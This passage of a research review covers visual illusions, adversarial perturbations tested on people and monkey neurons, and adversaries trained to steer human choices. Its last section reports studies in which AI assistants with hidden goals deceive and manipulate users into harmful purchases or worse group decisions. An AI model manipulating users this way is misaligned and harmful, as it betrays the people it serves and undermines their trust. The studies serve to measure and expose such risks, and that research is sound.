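The rotating snakes illusion may come from the way visual neurons respond rather than from an assumption about the world. One explanation is that these neurons respond at different speeds to high and low contrast, so signals from neighbouring patches arrive slightly out of step, much as they would if the pattern were moving. Eye movements keep refreshing those signals. *On the role of spatial phase and phase correlation in vision* reports that the motion weakens when people deliberately keep their eyes still. In *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity*, Bach and Atala-Gérard (2020) reproduced the effect with a model of ordinary motion detectors whose responses level off when the signal is strong. The model also predicted the weak reverse rotation that appears with certain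 pairs of greys.

The idea of misapplied assumptions therefore explains some illusions much better than others. Illusions also don't seem to come from one general weakness. Jastrzębowska and colleagues tested 30 people on 13 illusions and found that how strongly a person was affected by one did little to predict how strongly they were affected by the others, except for close variants.

### Whether networks give the same answers

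People designed illusions for human eyes, so testing networks on them can show whether errors transfer from people to networks. If networks make the same errors, those errors probably don't depend on details of the brain.

Early results gave this some support. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies from 2019 onward in which networks trained only to recognise objects responded to brightness and size illusions somewhat as people do. Other researchers trained networks on people's judgments of illusions, which shows only that a network can learn to imitate those judgments.

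Recent work mostly concerns vision-language models, which produce text answers to questions about pictures. Unlike early networks, these models are trained on data that includes the famous illusions and explanations of them. So if a model outputs that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal, it may have compared them, or it may have recognised the figure and reproduced the usual answer.

In 2025, most of the evidence suggested that models were recalling the well-known answers to illusions. Shinozaki and colleagues made fake illusions, in which the circle that looks larger really is larger. They tested each model on the fake versions of genuine illusions for which it had correctly answered questions about both the real and apparent sizes. With the simplest prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o got both answers right on 14.3% of the fakes and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 on none. The most common human answers were right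 on all of them. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) likewise found that five leading models kept giving the well-known answer on altered illusions and scored no better than chance overall.

In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models and gave a model credit only if it answered both "are they the same?" and "are they different?" correctly. GPT-5 scored 91.7% on the classic figures and 4.5% after the researchers changed them so that the usual answer was wrong. When the researchers removed the parts that cause the illusion, GPT-5 still fell from 96.6% to 52.2% after the same kind of change. Besides recalling the usual answer, it was apparently missing many plain differences in size or shade.

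Newer models are better at seeing such differences. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) drew 300 new pictures based on 25 illusions and collected 460,800 answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. On plain figures with a real difference of 10%, Sonnet chose correctly at least 99% of the time. It almost never gave the illusory answer when asked which line *is* longer, but the illusory answers returned when it was asked which line *looks* longer, even when it was told that the lines were equal.

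Watanabe also drew each illusion in reverse, for example with the fins swapped, so that a model merely biased toward the word "top" would name the illusory side half the time. When Sonnet could reason before answering, it named the illusory side in 85% of the answers that chose a side, even after learning the truth. For the Müller-Lyer lines and the checker shadow, the rate was essentially 100%. When the prompt falsely stated that the other line was slightly longer, the models still mostly chose the illusory side, although Sonnet usually accepted such hints about plain figures.

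Recall still explained some of the answers. For five of the 25 illusions, at least one model gave the illusory answer just as often when the drawing no longer produced the effect. One of the five was the Kanizsa triangle, where people see the edges of a triangle that isn't there. The models also reported rotation in a version of the snakes that looks still to people. On the real snakes, 99% of the answers from Sonnet with reasoning gave the direction that people see. Those answers could come from the picture, or from the published rule that the rings seem to turn from black toward the darker grey. Watanabe collected no human answers and concluded that the results cannot separate a human-like bias from learned knowledge of how people describe such figures.

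A less famous illusion might settle this. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026) used a short slanted line that points at the top dot in a column of 11. In the study, 131 people had to say which dot the line would hit if it continued. Their average answer was between the fourth and fifth dots, and only six chose the right one. Five vision-language models also chose dots that were too low, with 2 correct answers in 299 trials. The team asked four models to name the illusion and none could, so the models' answers probably didn't come from memorization.

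However, the design has a weakness because the correct dot is at the very top, so any wrong choice is too low. Someone who chose dots at random would be five places too low on average. People were about four places too low, and three of the five models were between 4.8 and 5.2 places too low. Those three may share the human bias, or simply favour the middle of the column when unsure.

The team also examined the internals of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Its image-processing part contained accurate information about the line's angle, so the error must have arisen later. In the middle layers of the language part, the digit 1 briefly became the most likely answer before a number near 5 replaced it. Watanabe and colleagues take this to mean that the model computes the right answer and then replaces it with a human-like one. But 1 is also a common default when a model is about to produce a number.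 Testing a line that pointed at the seventh dot would distinguish between these explanations, and the team recommends using a correct dot nearer the middle.

Current models reproduce several illusions in ways that depend on the picture, but nobody has shown that they do so for the same reasons as people. The models learned from enormous amounts of human description, so some of the agreement may come from those descriptions rather than from solving the same visual problem.

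### Whether illusions are human adversarial examples

| | Visual illusions | Perturbed photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Known right answer | Yes, for length, light and motion | Only the original label, which becomes less reliable as changes grow |
| Size of change | Obvious, though sometimes confined to a few pixels | From barely visible to moderate |
| Discovery | Mostly by hand and eye | By calculation on networks |
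| Control over the error | Direction and strength, for one property | A chosen category, with widely varying success |
| Persistence | Survives long viewing and knowing the truth | Uncertain for long viewing |

The size of the change depends heavily on the measure used. A black image of 224 by 224 pixels might contain two bare white lines, each 100 pixels long and two pixels thick. Adding fins in the proportions that Jastrzębowska and colleagues used changes about 900 of the image's 150,528 pixel values, each by the full range from 0 to 1. The Euclidean size of this change is about √900, or 30, which equals the main budget in the strong-redirection experiment. But the full range is 255 levels, so the fins would exceed any of the limits on the largest change to a single value.

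Discovery by hand and discovery by search also overlap a little. Atala-Gérard and Bach found the reverse rotation by systematically varying two shades of grey and measuring what people saw. Searching with human observers is practical with two numbers to adjust, but it would be hopeless with 150,528.

The Müller-Lyer figure can reasonably be called an adversarial example. People correctly judge two plain lines to be equal. A designer then adds fins to cause a mistake, and can choose which line will look longer by choosing which way the fins point. The lines stay the same length, so the right answer cannot have changed. This makes the mistake clearer than when a dog picture is altered to look like a cat. The fins are visible, but the definition doesn't require an invisible change. Elsayed and colleagues described their perturbed photographs as a new class of illusions shared by people and networks.

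The case against counting illusions as adversarial examples is that they lack what made adversarial examples surprising. An attacker can slightly change almost any photograph that a standard network labels correctly to get almost any wrong label. Illusions mostly depend on special figures, and each one shifts a single property by a limited amount. The fins in the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, change how long a line looks, but people still see a line. The checker shadow is an even weaker candidate, since people who say its two squares are different shades are right about the scene the picture represents.

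If an adversarial example is any input designed to cause a mistake, the Müller-Lyer figure and the rotating snakes qualify. But researchers are looking for a narrower weakness, in which a small change to an ordinary photograph makes people put it in the wrong category, and these illusions don't show that people have it. They do weaken one argument that people are safe from it, which is that extra viewing time and feedback between brain areas are supposed to let people check a first impression. People can look at these figures for as long as they like, know the answer and still see them wrongly.

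Illusions also suggest a better standard than human labels. Researchers could search for small changes to the surroundings of two equal lines that make one look longer, without altering the lines themselves, instead of changing a photograph of a dog so that people see a cat. They could then check people's judgments against the measured lengths of the lines.

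## Whether a better model of the observer gives a stronger attack

Attackers designed most of the perturbations described above on networks that were trained on labelled photographs and never fitted to a human observer. Even without this fitting, switching from standard to adversarially trained networks made the attacks on people far stronger. People's remaining resistance may come from the brain itself, or it may mostly be due to how little attackers have known about the people they were trying to fool.

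An attack can fail because the observer is robust or because the attacker's model of the observer is poor, and neural networks show why the two are hard to tell apart. An attacker with full access to a standard network can make it mislabel almost any photograph. Yet a targeted perturbation designed on one network rarely makes another give the target label. Someone who had seen only the failed transfer might think the second network was robust.

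### What each answer predicts

Suppose that an observer's response to a small change is a weighted sum of the changes to the pixel values, as in the toy classifier of cats and dogs. The best perturbation then points along the observer's own weights, w. An attacker who has only a model of the observer will push in a somewhat different direction, at an angle θ to the best one, and get

effect = ε × (size of w) × cos θ.

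For random noise on a 224 by 224 colour image, cos θ is typically about 1/388. A model that achieves 0.1 is therefore about 39 times as effective as noise, but an attacker with a perfect model would get the same effect from a tenth of the budget. Nobody knows what cos θ is for people. If it were 0.1, a perfect model could reduce the budget of 30 in the nine-category experiment to 3, or about 2 levels per pixel value.

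If people resist adversarial images mostly because attackers lack good models of human vision, the size of the change needed to alter people's answers should keep shrinking as those models improve. If the resistance comes from the brain itself, the size should level off, probably at a point where the picture has visibly gained features of the target.

Another approach is to make a network more like the brain and test whether it becomes harder to attack. The attacker can have full access to such a network, so any gain in robustness can't be due to the attacker's ignorance of it. *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge in Neurally Aligned Models* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier findings that training networks to match activity in human visual cortex makes them more robust, and that matching later visual areas helps more. It tests whether the gain comes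 from relying less on fine detail. The brain-matched networks did rely less on it, but giving other networks a similar preference directly did not make them more robust. The brain's way of representing pictures therefore seems to provide some real protection, for reasons that are still unclear, but these results don't show how much it protects a person.

### Attacks designed with face neurons

*Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) used recordings from a macaque's brain to design its attack. The recordings came from 22 neurons in the face patches, small regions of the inferior temporal cortex that respond mainly to faces. This cortex is the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. The researchers fitted weighted sums of responses in the late layers of a standard network to predict how strongly each neuron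 would fire. The fit was rough. The paper reports it both as about 40% of the variance explained and as a correlation of 0.4, which would ordinarily mean 16%.

To make a human face look like a monkey's, researchers changed its pixels until a model predicted the neural firing pattern that real monkey faces produce. They compared this method with perturbations designed on 14 networks without neural recordings, and with several ways of blending the face with a picture of a monkey. The average pixel change ranged from 14 to 28 levels.

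The team first showed the pictures to two monkeys for 100 milliseconds each. A program trained to tell human from monkey faces using only the neurons' firing was right about 98% of the time on unaltered faces. When the largest changes were allowed, it classified 19% of the human faces altered with the neural model as monkeys. The figure was 21% for human faces blended with a monkey-like version of the same face made by an image generator, so using neural recordings gave no clear advantage when the pictures were tested on the neurons themselves.

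They made more difference to people. Online participants saw each picture for 1 or 1.5 seconds (the paper gives both figures), with no mask, and chose between two answers. Only four or five people judged each picture.

| Change | Most effective method | Target answers at the largest budget | Average change for 50% target answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | Matching the predicted firing | 64% | 27 levels |
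| Monkey face to human face | Blending with an aligned human face | 77% | 23 levels |
| Noise to face | Blending with a face | 94% | About 8 levels (extrapolated) |

Blurring, scrambling and other untargeted damage made people call a human face a monkey at most 14% of the time. The perturbations from the 14 networks were generally ineffective, perhaps because people had much longer to look than in the 2018 experiment.

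The recordings gave the best attack on people in only one of the three directions, though it was the hardest one. It is also unclear how much the neurons contributed, because Yuan and colleagues did not test an attack that used no recordings and made the network's late responses match those it gives to monkey faces. That attack might have worked too.

The budgets were also large. The nearest of 250 monkey faces was typically 53 levels away from a human face, so a blend at 28 levels was about half monkey. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) criticised the study for this in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*. The study's budgets ran from about 21 to 43 on the Euclidean scale for colour images, and they point out that an attacker with a budget above 20 can paste in an object from the target category.

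Yuan and colleagues also found that an average change of about 1.4 levels was enough for half of the altered human faces to fool their 14 networks, compared with 27 for people. That is about a nineteenfold gap, though the paper reports more than a hundredfold because it compares squared changes. Some of the gap exists because the attackers knew everything about the networks and very little about the people.

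### Sensitive neurons

Guo and colleagues worked with much smaller changes and asked how far they could move the response of one place in the brain. They recorded 21 sites in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, where a site is the signal from one electrode, usually from several neighbouring neurons. They defined a site's sensitivity as

the largest |r(x + d) − r(x)| for any d of size up to ε, divided by σ.

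Here r(x) is the site's response to picture x, and σ is how much that response normally varies from picture to picture. Dividing by σ lets us compare a site with a network unit, whose output has no natural scale.

The researchers could not search every possible perturbation d, so they improved their model of the sites over six days. The model started as an adversarially trained network. Each day they used the current model to design perturbations, showed the pictures to the monkey, and refit the model overnight on the new recordings. The measured effect at a Euclidean budget of 1 grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth. Because the sites and the budget stayed the same while the model improved, this is the most direct evidence that knowing the observer better strengthens an attack.

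By the last day, the sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in a standard network, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The sites' true sensitivity is probably higher, because only the attack on the sites relied on an imperfect model.

A budget of 1 is less than it takes to turn a single pixel from black to white. When 50 people had to say whether two pictures were identical, they detected perturbations of that size with 51% accuracy, and guessing would give 50%. Pictures from some categories barely make a site fire. An average budget of 4 was enough to raise a site's response to such a picture to the level produced by its preferred category. At a budget of 10, the altered pictures produced about 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for pictures from the preferred category, though they usually still didn't look like anything from that category.

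### Why the percept can stay stable

Neurons involved in recognising objects can respond very differently to two pictures that look the same to a person. The person's answer depends on many neurons, and a perturbation that strongly changes one neuron's response may hardly affect the others.

Suppose that the brain tells cats from dogs by averaging 100 neurons, each of which fires 2 units more for a dog. Suppose also that the largest image change an attacker is allowed to make can raise any one neuron by 2 units, enough to make it respond to a cat as it would to a dog. Raising one neuron this way raises the average by only 0.02. The attacker could instead raise all 100 neurons together. If each responds to a different, unrelated pattern of pixel changes, the attacker has to fit 100 patterns within the same limit. Euclidean size is the square root of a sum of squares, so each neuron then rises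 by 2/√100, or 0.2 units, and so does the average. To make the average match a dog's, the attacker would need an image change ten times as large.

This protection depends on the neurons having different weaknesses. If they all responded to the same pattern, one perturbation would move them all by 2 units and averaging would not help. Measuring one site at a time can't show which case is closer to the truth.

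Guo and colleagues suggest that some unknown mechanism may correct errors across the population of neurons or in a later brain area. They also take seriously the possibility that human recognition is less robust than it seems, and propose repeating their daily refitting with people's answers instead of the responses of a monkey's neurons.

### Pushing many neurons at once

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues targeted small groups of sites, typically ten, rather than single sites. They chose a pattern of change, such as more firing at three sites and no change at the other seven, then searched for a perturbation that would produce it. On the first day of each experiment, they recorded responses to at least 10,000 photographs and fitted an adversarially trained network to those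 responses overnight. They tested perturbations of new photographs the next day.

The researchers split the measured change into a part along the chosen direction and an unwanted part at right angles to it, scaled to be comparable. Across three monkeys, the part along the chosen direction averaged 2.7 standard deviations of the normal response, a large shift given that about four standard deviations cover a site's whole normal range. It was 2.6 times the size of the unwanted part. The unwanted part varied from picture to picture, and averaging over several pictures raised the ratio to 4.9.

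The perturbation had to be different for each photograph. When the team searched for a single pattern that would work on any picture, the model predicted no net effect. This limits such attacks in practice, because the attacker has to know what the viewer is about to see.

The model also predicted more precise control than the team achieved. To find out why, the team replaced the monkey with units from a copy of the network, so the fitted model had the right structure and any error had to come from the fitting. Even with as many training pictures as ImageNet contains, control was about five times less precise than predicted. More recordings of the same kind may therefore not be enough for a near-perfect attack.

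The altered photographs looked almost unchanged to the researchers, who suggest that many different states of the inferior temporal cortex may correspond to the same percept. They left tests of what viewers perceive to future work. If they are right, an attacker could control these neurons very precisely without changing what anyone reports seeing.

### Why good predictions do not guarantee control

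A "better model" usually means one that predicts responses more accurately. For an attacker, that turns out to be a poor measure.

In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted a standard network and an adversarially trained one to the same sites in the face patches of two macaques. At many sites, both networks predicted responses to new photographs almost equally well. They then used each network to make 11 versions of each of ten photographs, designed to produce steadily increasing firing. The correlation between intended and measured firing averaged 0.86 in one monkey and 0.71 in the other for the adversarially trained network, compared with 0.47 and 0.31 for the standard one. The adversarially trained network had mostly strengthened the contours of faces, while the standard one had changed textures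 such as hair and fur.

They tested only the five most reliable sites in each monkey, but the pattern held up in a larger study. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes tests of ten networks using recordings from five macaques, including recordings from areas at earlier stages of vision. Most of the networks predicted responses about equally well, but the adversarially trained ones controlled firing most consistently.

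Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain how a model can predict well but guide an attack poorly. A fitted model assigns a weight to each feature of a picture. Natural photographs vary a lot in some features and very little in others, especially fine detail. If a feature hardly varies, a badly wrong weight on it hardly affects the predictions, so fitting does little to correct it. But an attacker changes the picture in proportion to the weights, so a weight that is much too large leads the attacker to change that feature a lot.

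A made-up neuron shows how large the problem can be. It responds only to outline, with a weight of 1. The model gives outline the correct weight but wrongly gives fine texture a weight of 3. Among natural photographs, outline has a standard deviation of 1 and texture one of 0.1, and they vary independently. The model's predictions therefore correlate with the neuron's responses at 1/√1.09, or about 0.96. But an attacker who follows the model mostly changes texture. The outline changes by only 1/√10, or about 32%, of the total size of the change, and the model predicts an effect ten times as large as the real one.

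The example also fits their finding that some models unable to drive neurons can still predict which pictures made with other models will drive them. The model in the example predicts the neuron's response perfectly when only the picture's outline has changed.

Models of the human brain seem to have the same problem. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) fitted 14 standard networks to the brain scans of four people. The networks predicted the scans about equally well, but perturbations with a Euclidean budget of 5, which pilot tests suggested people could not see, greatly changed the predictions. Perturbations designed on one standard network had little effect on the others. Those designed on adversarially trained networks had to be larger to change the predictions as much, but they transferred better and changed the pictures in recognisable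 ways, such as making part of a scene look more like a face.

McNeal and Ratan Murty take the large changes in the standard models' output as a sign that the models differ from the brain, since the perturbations were invisible. The results from monkeys make that inference doubtful, because Guo and colleagues found large changes in neurons' firing with perturbations of similar size. A scan averages over many neurons, so it might be steadier than recordings from any one site, but McNeal and Ratan Murty could not check this because they did not scan anyone looking at the altered pictures. The perturbations' failure to transfer between models is better evidence, because if standard networks are sensitive in mostly unrelated directions, they can't all match the brain.

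Adversarial training can make a model's predictions worse while improving control. An earlier version of this work, *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models* (McNeal, Deb and Ratan Murty, 2025), reports that adversarial training reduced accuracy on brain data. An attacker who chooses a model by accuracy alone might therefore pick the wrong one.

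### Fitting a model to one person

Averages over many participants would hide any weakness peculiar to one person. Wei and colleagues looked for differences between individuals using their pictures designed to fall between two digits. After excluding 154 of 400 participants for failing attention checks, they had 116,715 answers from 246 people.

They first trained networks on everyone's answers, which improved predictions on new pictures by about 20%. Training a separate copy on each participant's own answers added about 5% and helped for 241 of the 246 participants. So, at least with about 500 answers per person, most of what the networks could learn was common to everyone. The individual models helped most on the pictures that people disagreed about most.

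The team then brought 18 new participants into the laboratory and formed 18 pairs, with each person in two of them. Everyone judged about 500 pictures, and the team fitted a network to each person's judgments. For each pair, the team generated about 180 new pictures meant to make one person see, say, a 3 and the other a 5.

The share of pictures on which the two people split between the intended digits was only about 3 percentage points higher than in the first set. When they did split, the share of cases in which each person gave the answer intended for them rose by about 12%. A model of people in general might find pictures that divide opinion, but it can't predict which person will give which answer. The second increase therefore suggests that the networks had learned something about individuals, though too little to control their answers reliably.

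### How far the trend reaches

Knowing more about the observer has strengthened attacks on single sites, on groups of sites and, slightly, on individual people. So at least some of the resistance seen in earlier experiments came from poor models. The models could still improve a lot, since the adversarially trained networks that Reznik and colleagues tested could not predict people's choices on pictures made to divide them.

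These results are still far from demonstrating a human adversarial example. Firing in a monkey's brain does not show what anyone sees, and the perturbations with the strongest effects on neurons seemed to leave the picture looking the same. The digit experiment did change people's answers, but it used shapes that could reasonably be read either way. Reading a shape halfway between a 3 and a 5 as a 3 is not a mistake, let alone a confident one about a clear picture. Yuan and colleagues came closest, since they started with clear faces and gave people time to look. But they allowed changes large enough that some of the altered faces may really have looked more like a monkey's than a human's, and participants had only two answers to choose from, so they could not say that a face looked like a mixture.

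The trend also covers too short a range to show where it ends. The 2.7-fold gain came from four rounds of refitting on one monkey, and no comparable series exists for people naming ordinary photographs. Without one, we cannot tell whether the change needed to mislead them would keep shrinking until it was invisible, or stop shrinking while the target was still plainly visible.

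## Whether choices and feelings can be steered in the same way

The experiments described so far asked people what a picture shows. Someone trying to manipulate people usually wants to change something else, such as whom they trust, what they buy or how long they stay on a website. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues suggested that an attacker could train an ensemble of networks on people's ratings of how trustworthy faces look, then use it to design perturbations that make a face look more or less trustworthy. The altered pictures might appear in news reports or political advertising. The team also suggested that perturbations could help radiologists or air traffic controllers stay attentive, but they tested neither idea.

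### From a slight bias to manipulation

Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on both Google perturbation studies, argued in the 2023 talk that people may be open to the kind of precise control that adversarial examples give over neural networks. A small perturbation can make a network give almost any answer, and some of these perturbations also affect people. Twitter's algorithm could keep Sohl-Dickstein scrolling for two hours just by rearranging existing posts. A system that generated video, sound and text for one person, based on their online history, would be much harder to resist.

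Only the claim that perturbations affect people rests on a measurement, and the measured effect was a bias of about two percentage points in which of two nearly identical pictures looked more like a cat. The claims that perturbations could also change what people want or trust, have lasting effects on behaviour, or control people's choices are extrapolations from that result. Veerabadran and colleagues call their finding concerning but acknowledge that they did not directly test its practical implications.

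The worry that personalised media could manipulate people could be justified even if faint perturbations never have a larger effect than they did in the experiments, because such media would mostly work through stories, faces and arguments that people can see and understand.

Sohl-Dickstein's warning about "manipulative superstimuli" borrows from animal research the idea of a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated version of a natural signal that triggers a stronger response than the original. Elsayed and colleagues give the example of the cuckoo chick, whose begging calls and display lead birds of other species to feed it over their own young. They suggest that adversarial examples are supernormal stimuli for neural networks, and that stimuli designed to influence human emotion or behaviour might transfer from machines to people.

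The cuckoo shows that a brain can be exploited in ways that greatly harm its owner. But the cuckoo's signal is conspicuous, and it exaggerates a cue that the host birds already use. It is therefore more like the perturbations designed on adversarially trained networks, which add features that people recognise, than like faint patterns. Cuckoos also evolved alongside real hosts over many generations, whereas designers of image perturbations have had to work with imperfect models of people.

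### Editing pictures to change feelings

The closest test of the idea for feelings had a benign purpose. Gebhardt, Willardt and colleagues (2025), in *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media*, tried to make social media pictures less gripping. They trained a network on 20,460 pictures to predict two ratings: how pleasant a picture makes people feel and how intense the feeling is. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions were off by an average of 0.11 and 0.12. They then edited pictures to reduce

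(predicted pleasantness − 0.5)² + (predicted intensity)²,

which is zero when the predicted feeling is neutral and calm. This is much like the attack on a classifier, with a feeling in place of the wrong category. Instead of a fixed perturbation budget, each editing method had its own way of keeping the result close to the original.

One method adjusted only overall properties such as brightness and contrast. Another changed the picture's style but kept its content. The third could change what the picture showed. It regenerated the picture with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. In the first study, 56 people rated 12 photographs in five versions. The table compares each altered version with the originals, which people found slightly unpleasant on average.

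| Version | Pleasantness | Intensity | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Slightly lower | Lower | Lower |
| Overall adjustments | No reliable change | No reliable change | Lower |
| New style | Slightly lower | No reliable change | Lower |
| Regenerated | Much higher, close to neutral | Lower | No reliable change |

Only the regenerated pictures brought people's feelings closer to neutral, raising pleasantness by about 1.5 standard deviations and lowering intensity by a little under half a standard deviation. The other two editing methods did not, even though they moved the network's predictions further toward the target than regeneration did. Similarly, perturbations from standard networks strongly affect other networks but barely affect people.

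The regenerated pictures changed people's feelings because they showed different things. People in them looked older, wore more clothes or had different expressions, and some disappeared. In several cases the method also changed a person's apparent skin tone. Measured by pixel values, these edits were smaller than those of the other two methods, even though they changed the content more. If viewers feel calmer when a shirtless man is given a shirt, they haven't misperceived the picture.

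A second study tested whether the regenerated pictures would change behaviour. It analysed 182 people, who browsed for five minutes, starting in a feed of original, greyscale or regenerated pictures. After 30 seconds they could move to a second, unedited feed. The researchers had predicted that people would leave the edited feed sooner. They used only 268 of the 812 pictures collected, choosing ones where the edit was clean and visible, which should have made an effect easier to find. Time spent in the first feed did not differ between the groups (p = 0.87), and neither altered feed reliably changed how people said they felt compared with the originals.

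Among the 171 people who left, those with altered feeds left earlier. But Gebhardt and colleagues decided to make this comparison only after seeing the data. The comparison also leaves out the people who stayed for the full five minutes, six in the regenerated group and one in the original group. The researchers caution that a single rating after the feed may have missed real changes in feeling. Still, their results give little support to the idea that editing pictures can steer people's feelings without changing what the pictures show.

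### Training one machine on an imitation of people

Choices have been easier to steer. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, began by training a recurrent network to imitate people. A recurrent network keeps an internal state, a short list of numbers that it updates after every event, so its output can depend on what happened earlier. After each choice, the network received the choice and its result, then gave a probability for each possible next choice. Training adjusted its weights to minimise

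−Σ log P(the choice the person actually made),

summed over every choice by every person. The networks were tiny, with between 3 and 10 units in the recurrent layer.

The researchers then trained a second network, the adversary, to steer the imitation. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and gradually favours those that lead to higher scores. The adversary scored points when the imitation did what the researchers wanted. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many to run with real people. The researchers tested the adversary on human participants, recruited online, only after this training.

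| | Choosing an option | Withholding a response | Exchanging money |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the adversary controls | Which options would pay on each trial | The order of the shapes | How much money it returns |
| Constraint | Exactly 25 rewards for each option | Rare shapes on exactly 10% of trials | Five possible shares, ten rounds |
| People whose choices trained the imitation | 484 | 770 | 232 |
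| People who met the adversary | 157 | 139 | 209 (selfish), 155 (fair) |
| Result | Target option chosen 70% of the time | 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 in random order | Selfish version earned more; fair version reduced inequality |

In the first task, participants repeatedly chose between two squares and then saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary fixed which squares would pay. Its goal was to make people prefer one square, the target, although both squares had the same number of rewards.

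It did this by controlling which rewards people saw. Suppose the adversary assigns rewards to the other square only on trials where the imitation predicts a 90% chance that the person will pick the target. The person will then see only about 2.5 of that square's 25 rewards. If the target's rewards fall on similar trials, the person will see about 22.5 of those. In simulations, the adversary first assigned rewards to the target several times in a row. Once the imitation was likely to keep choosing the target, the adversary used up the other square's rewards on trials where they would go unseen, and assigned rewards to the target only occasionally to save them for later. When the imitation chose the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often.

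The adversary got the imitation to choose the target 76.4% of the time, so most of its effect carried over to new people. Attacks on vision have rarely transferred this well. The task probably makes transfer easier, because the adversary had only four options on each trial (reward the left square, the right, both or neither), far fewer than the ways to change a photograph's pixels.

A good model of the observer mattered here too. The researchers trained another adversary against Q-learning, a simple rule that keeps a running estimate of each option's value. It steered Q-learners to the target 73.4% of the time, but steered the model imitating people there only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained against the model imitating people steered Q-learners to the target 55.2% of the time.

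Participants' choices in this task were compared with an even split, not with the choices of people who faced a simpler reward schedule. The result therefore doesn't show how much the trained adversary improves on an obvious trick, such as rewarding the target square early and the other square late.

In the second task, people saw 350 shapes in quick succession. They had to press the space bar for a common shape and do nothing for a rare one. This adversary received no information about how the participant was doing. It put more of the rare shapes toward the end, when people are more likely to press by mistake. It also kept them spread out, since a cluster might have made people more careful. People made 2.2 more errors than with a random order, an increase of about 23%. Both figures exclude people who made 32 or more errors.

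The third task was a game of trust. In each of ten rounds, the participant received 20 units and could invest some of them with a partner, played by the adversary. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the partner decided how much to return. One version of the adversary was designed to earn as much as possible, and the other to equalize the two players' total earnings.

To equalise a single round in which the participant invests i units, the partner has to return a share of

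(2i − 10) / (3i)

of the tripled amount. For an investment of 10, this is a third: the partner returns 10 of the 30 units, and both end up with 20. For an investment below 5 the formula gives a negative share, which means that the partner cannot make the round equal. The fair adversary therefore had to encourage larger investments, and it did so with generous repayments in the early rounds. The selfish adversary also started generously, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round.

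The selfish adversary earned significantly more than a partner that chose its repayments at random. This comparison is weak because the random partner gave back half on average, and a partner that simply repaid less might also have earned more. The adversary's early generosity suggests that it had learned to build trust before exploiting it, but the earnings alone don't show how much that strategy contributed.

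These games were played for small sums of money. Amir Dezfouli told CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency where the work began, that the research was "theoretical" but that its implications could be staggering.

### A geometric account of the steering

The recurrent networks that imitated people were hard to interpret. In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues used smaller networks, with four units, to study how an adversary's rewards change people's behaviour in the first two tasks. They looked for fixed points. Suppose someone keeps choosing the same square and never wins. Their preference for it will drift and eventually settle at some level, which is the fixed point for "chose this square, no reward". There is another fixed point for "chose this square, reward".

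In the choice task, the fixed point for one square without reward moved from −0.24 normally to +1.11 with the adversary. If these numbers are the log-odds of choosing that square, the probability rose from about 44% to 75%. According to the second of two published abstracts, the fixed points after a reward did not reliably change (p = 0.396). This suggests that the adversary mainly changed how people responded to getting no reward, so that they stayed with the target anyway.

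This fits the tactic of rewarding the target only now and then. It may also be ordinary learning, since someone who has found that an option is rewarded only irregularly has little reason to abandon it after one failure. In the shape task, the fixed point for the rare shape changed sign, from −2.81 to +1.32, and the one for the common shape split into several unstable points.

George and colleagues also report that people's fixed points under ordinary conditions predicted how susceptible they were, with a correlation of −0.60. The 36% or so who resisted had started out nearly indifferent between the options. If susceptibility means how far a person's fixed point moved from its starting value, some of this correlation may be an artefact. When measurement error makes the starting value too low, the later rise will tend to look larger than it was.

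They propose using the method to audit apps and websites by fitting a small network to each user's behaviour and flagging any network whose fixed points have drifted outside the normal range. But a legitimate change in what an app offers could presumably cause drift too, so a flag would only be a reason to investigate.

### Steering with arguments

Conversation gives an adversary many more options than two squares do. *Learning to Lie* (2026) applies a similar method to teams of three people and an AI assistant who answer trivia questions together. The assistant learns a model of how the people's trust in it changes, then uses it to steer the group toward worse decisions. This worked with two different models of trust.

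*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 233 people. Participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each of the three scenarios had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a product that might not exist and a cheap one with costly subscriptions. Participants rated the options, talked for at least ten turns with an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then rated the options again.

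One assistant was meant to help. The other two had the hidden goal of promoting a particular harmful option, and one of these also had a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option or to the best one.

| | Helpful assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
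| Purchases: to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

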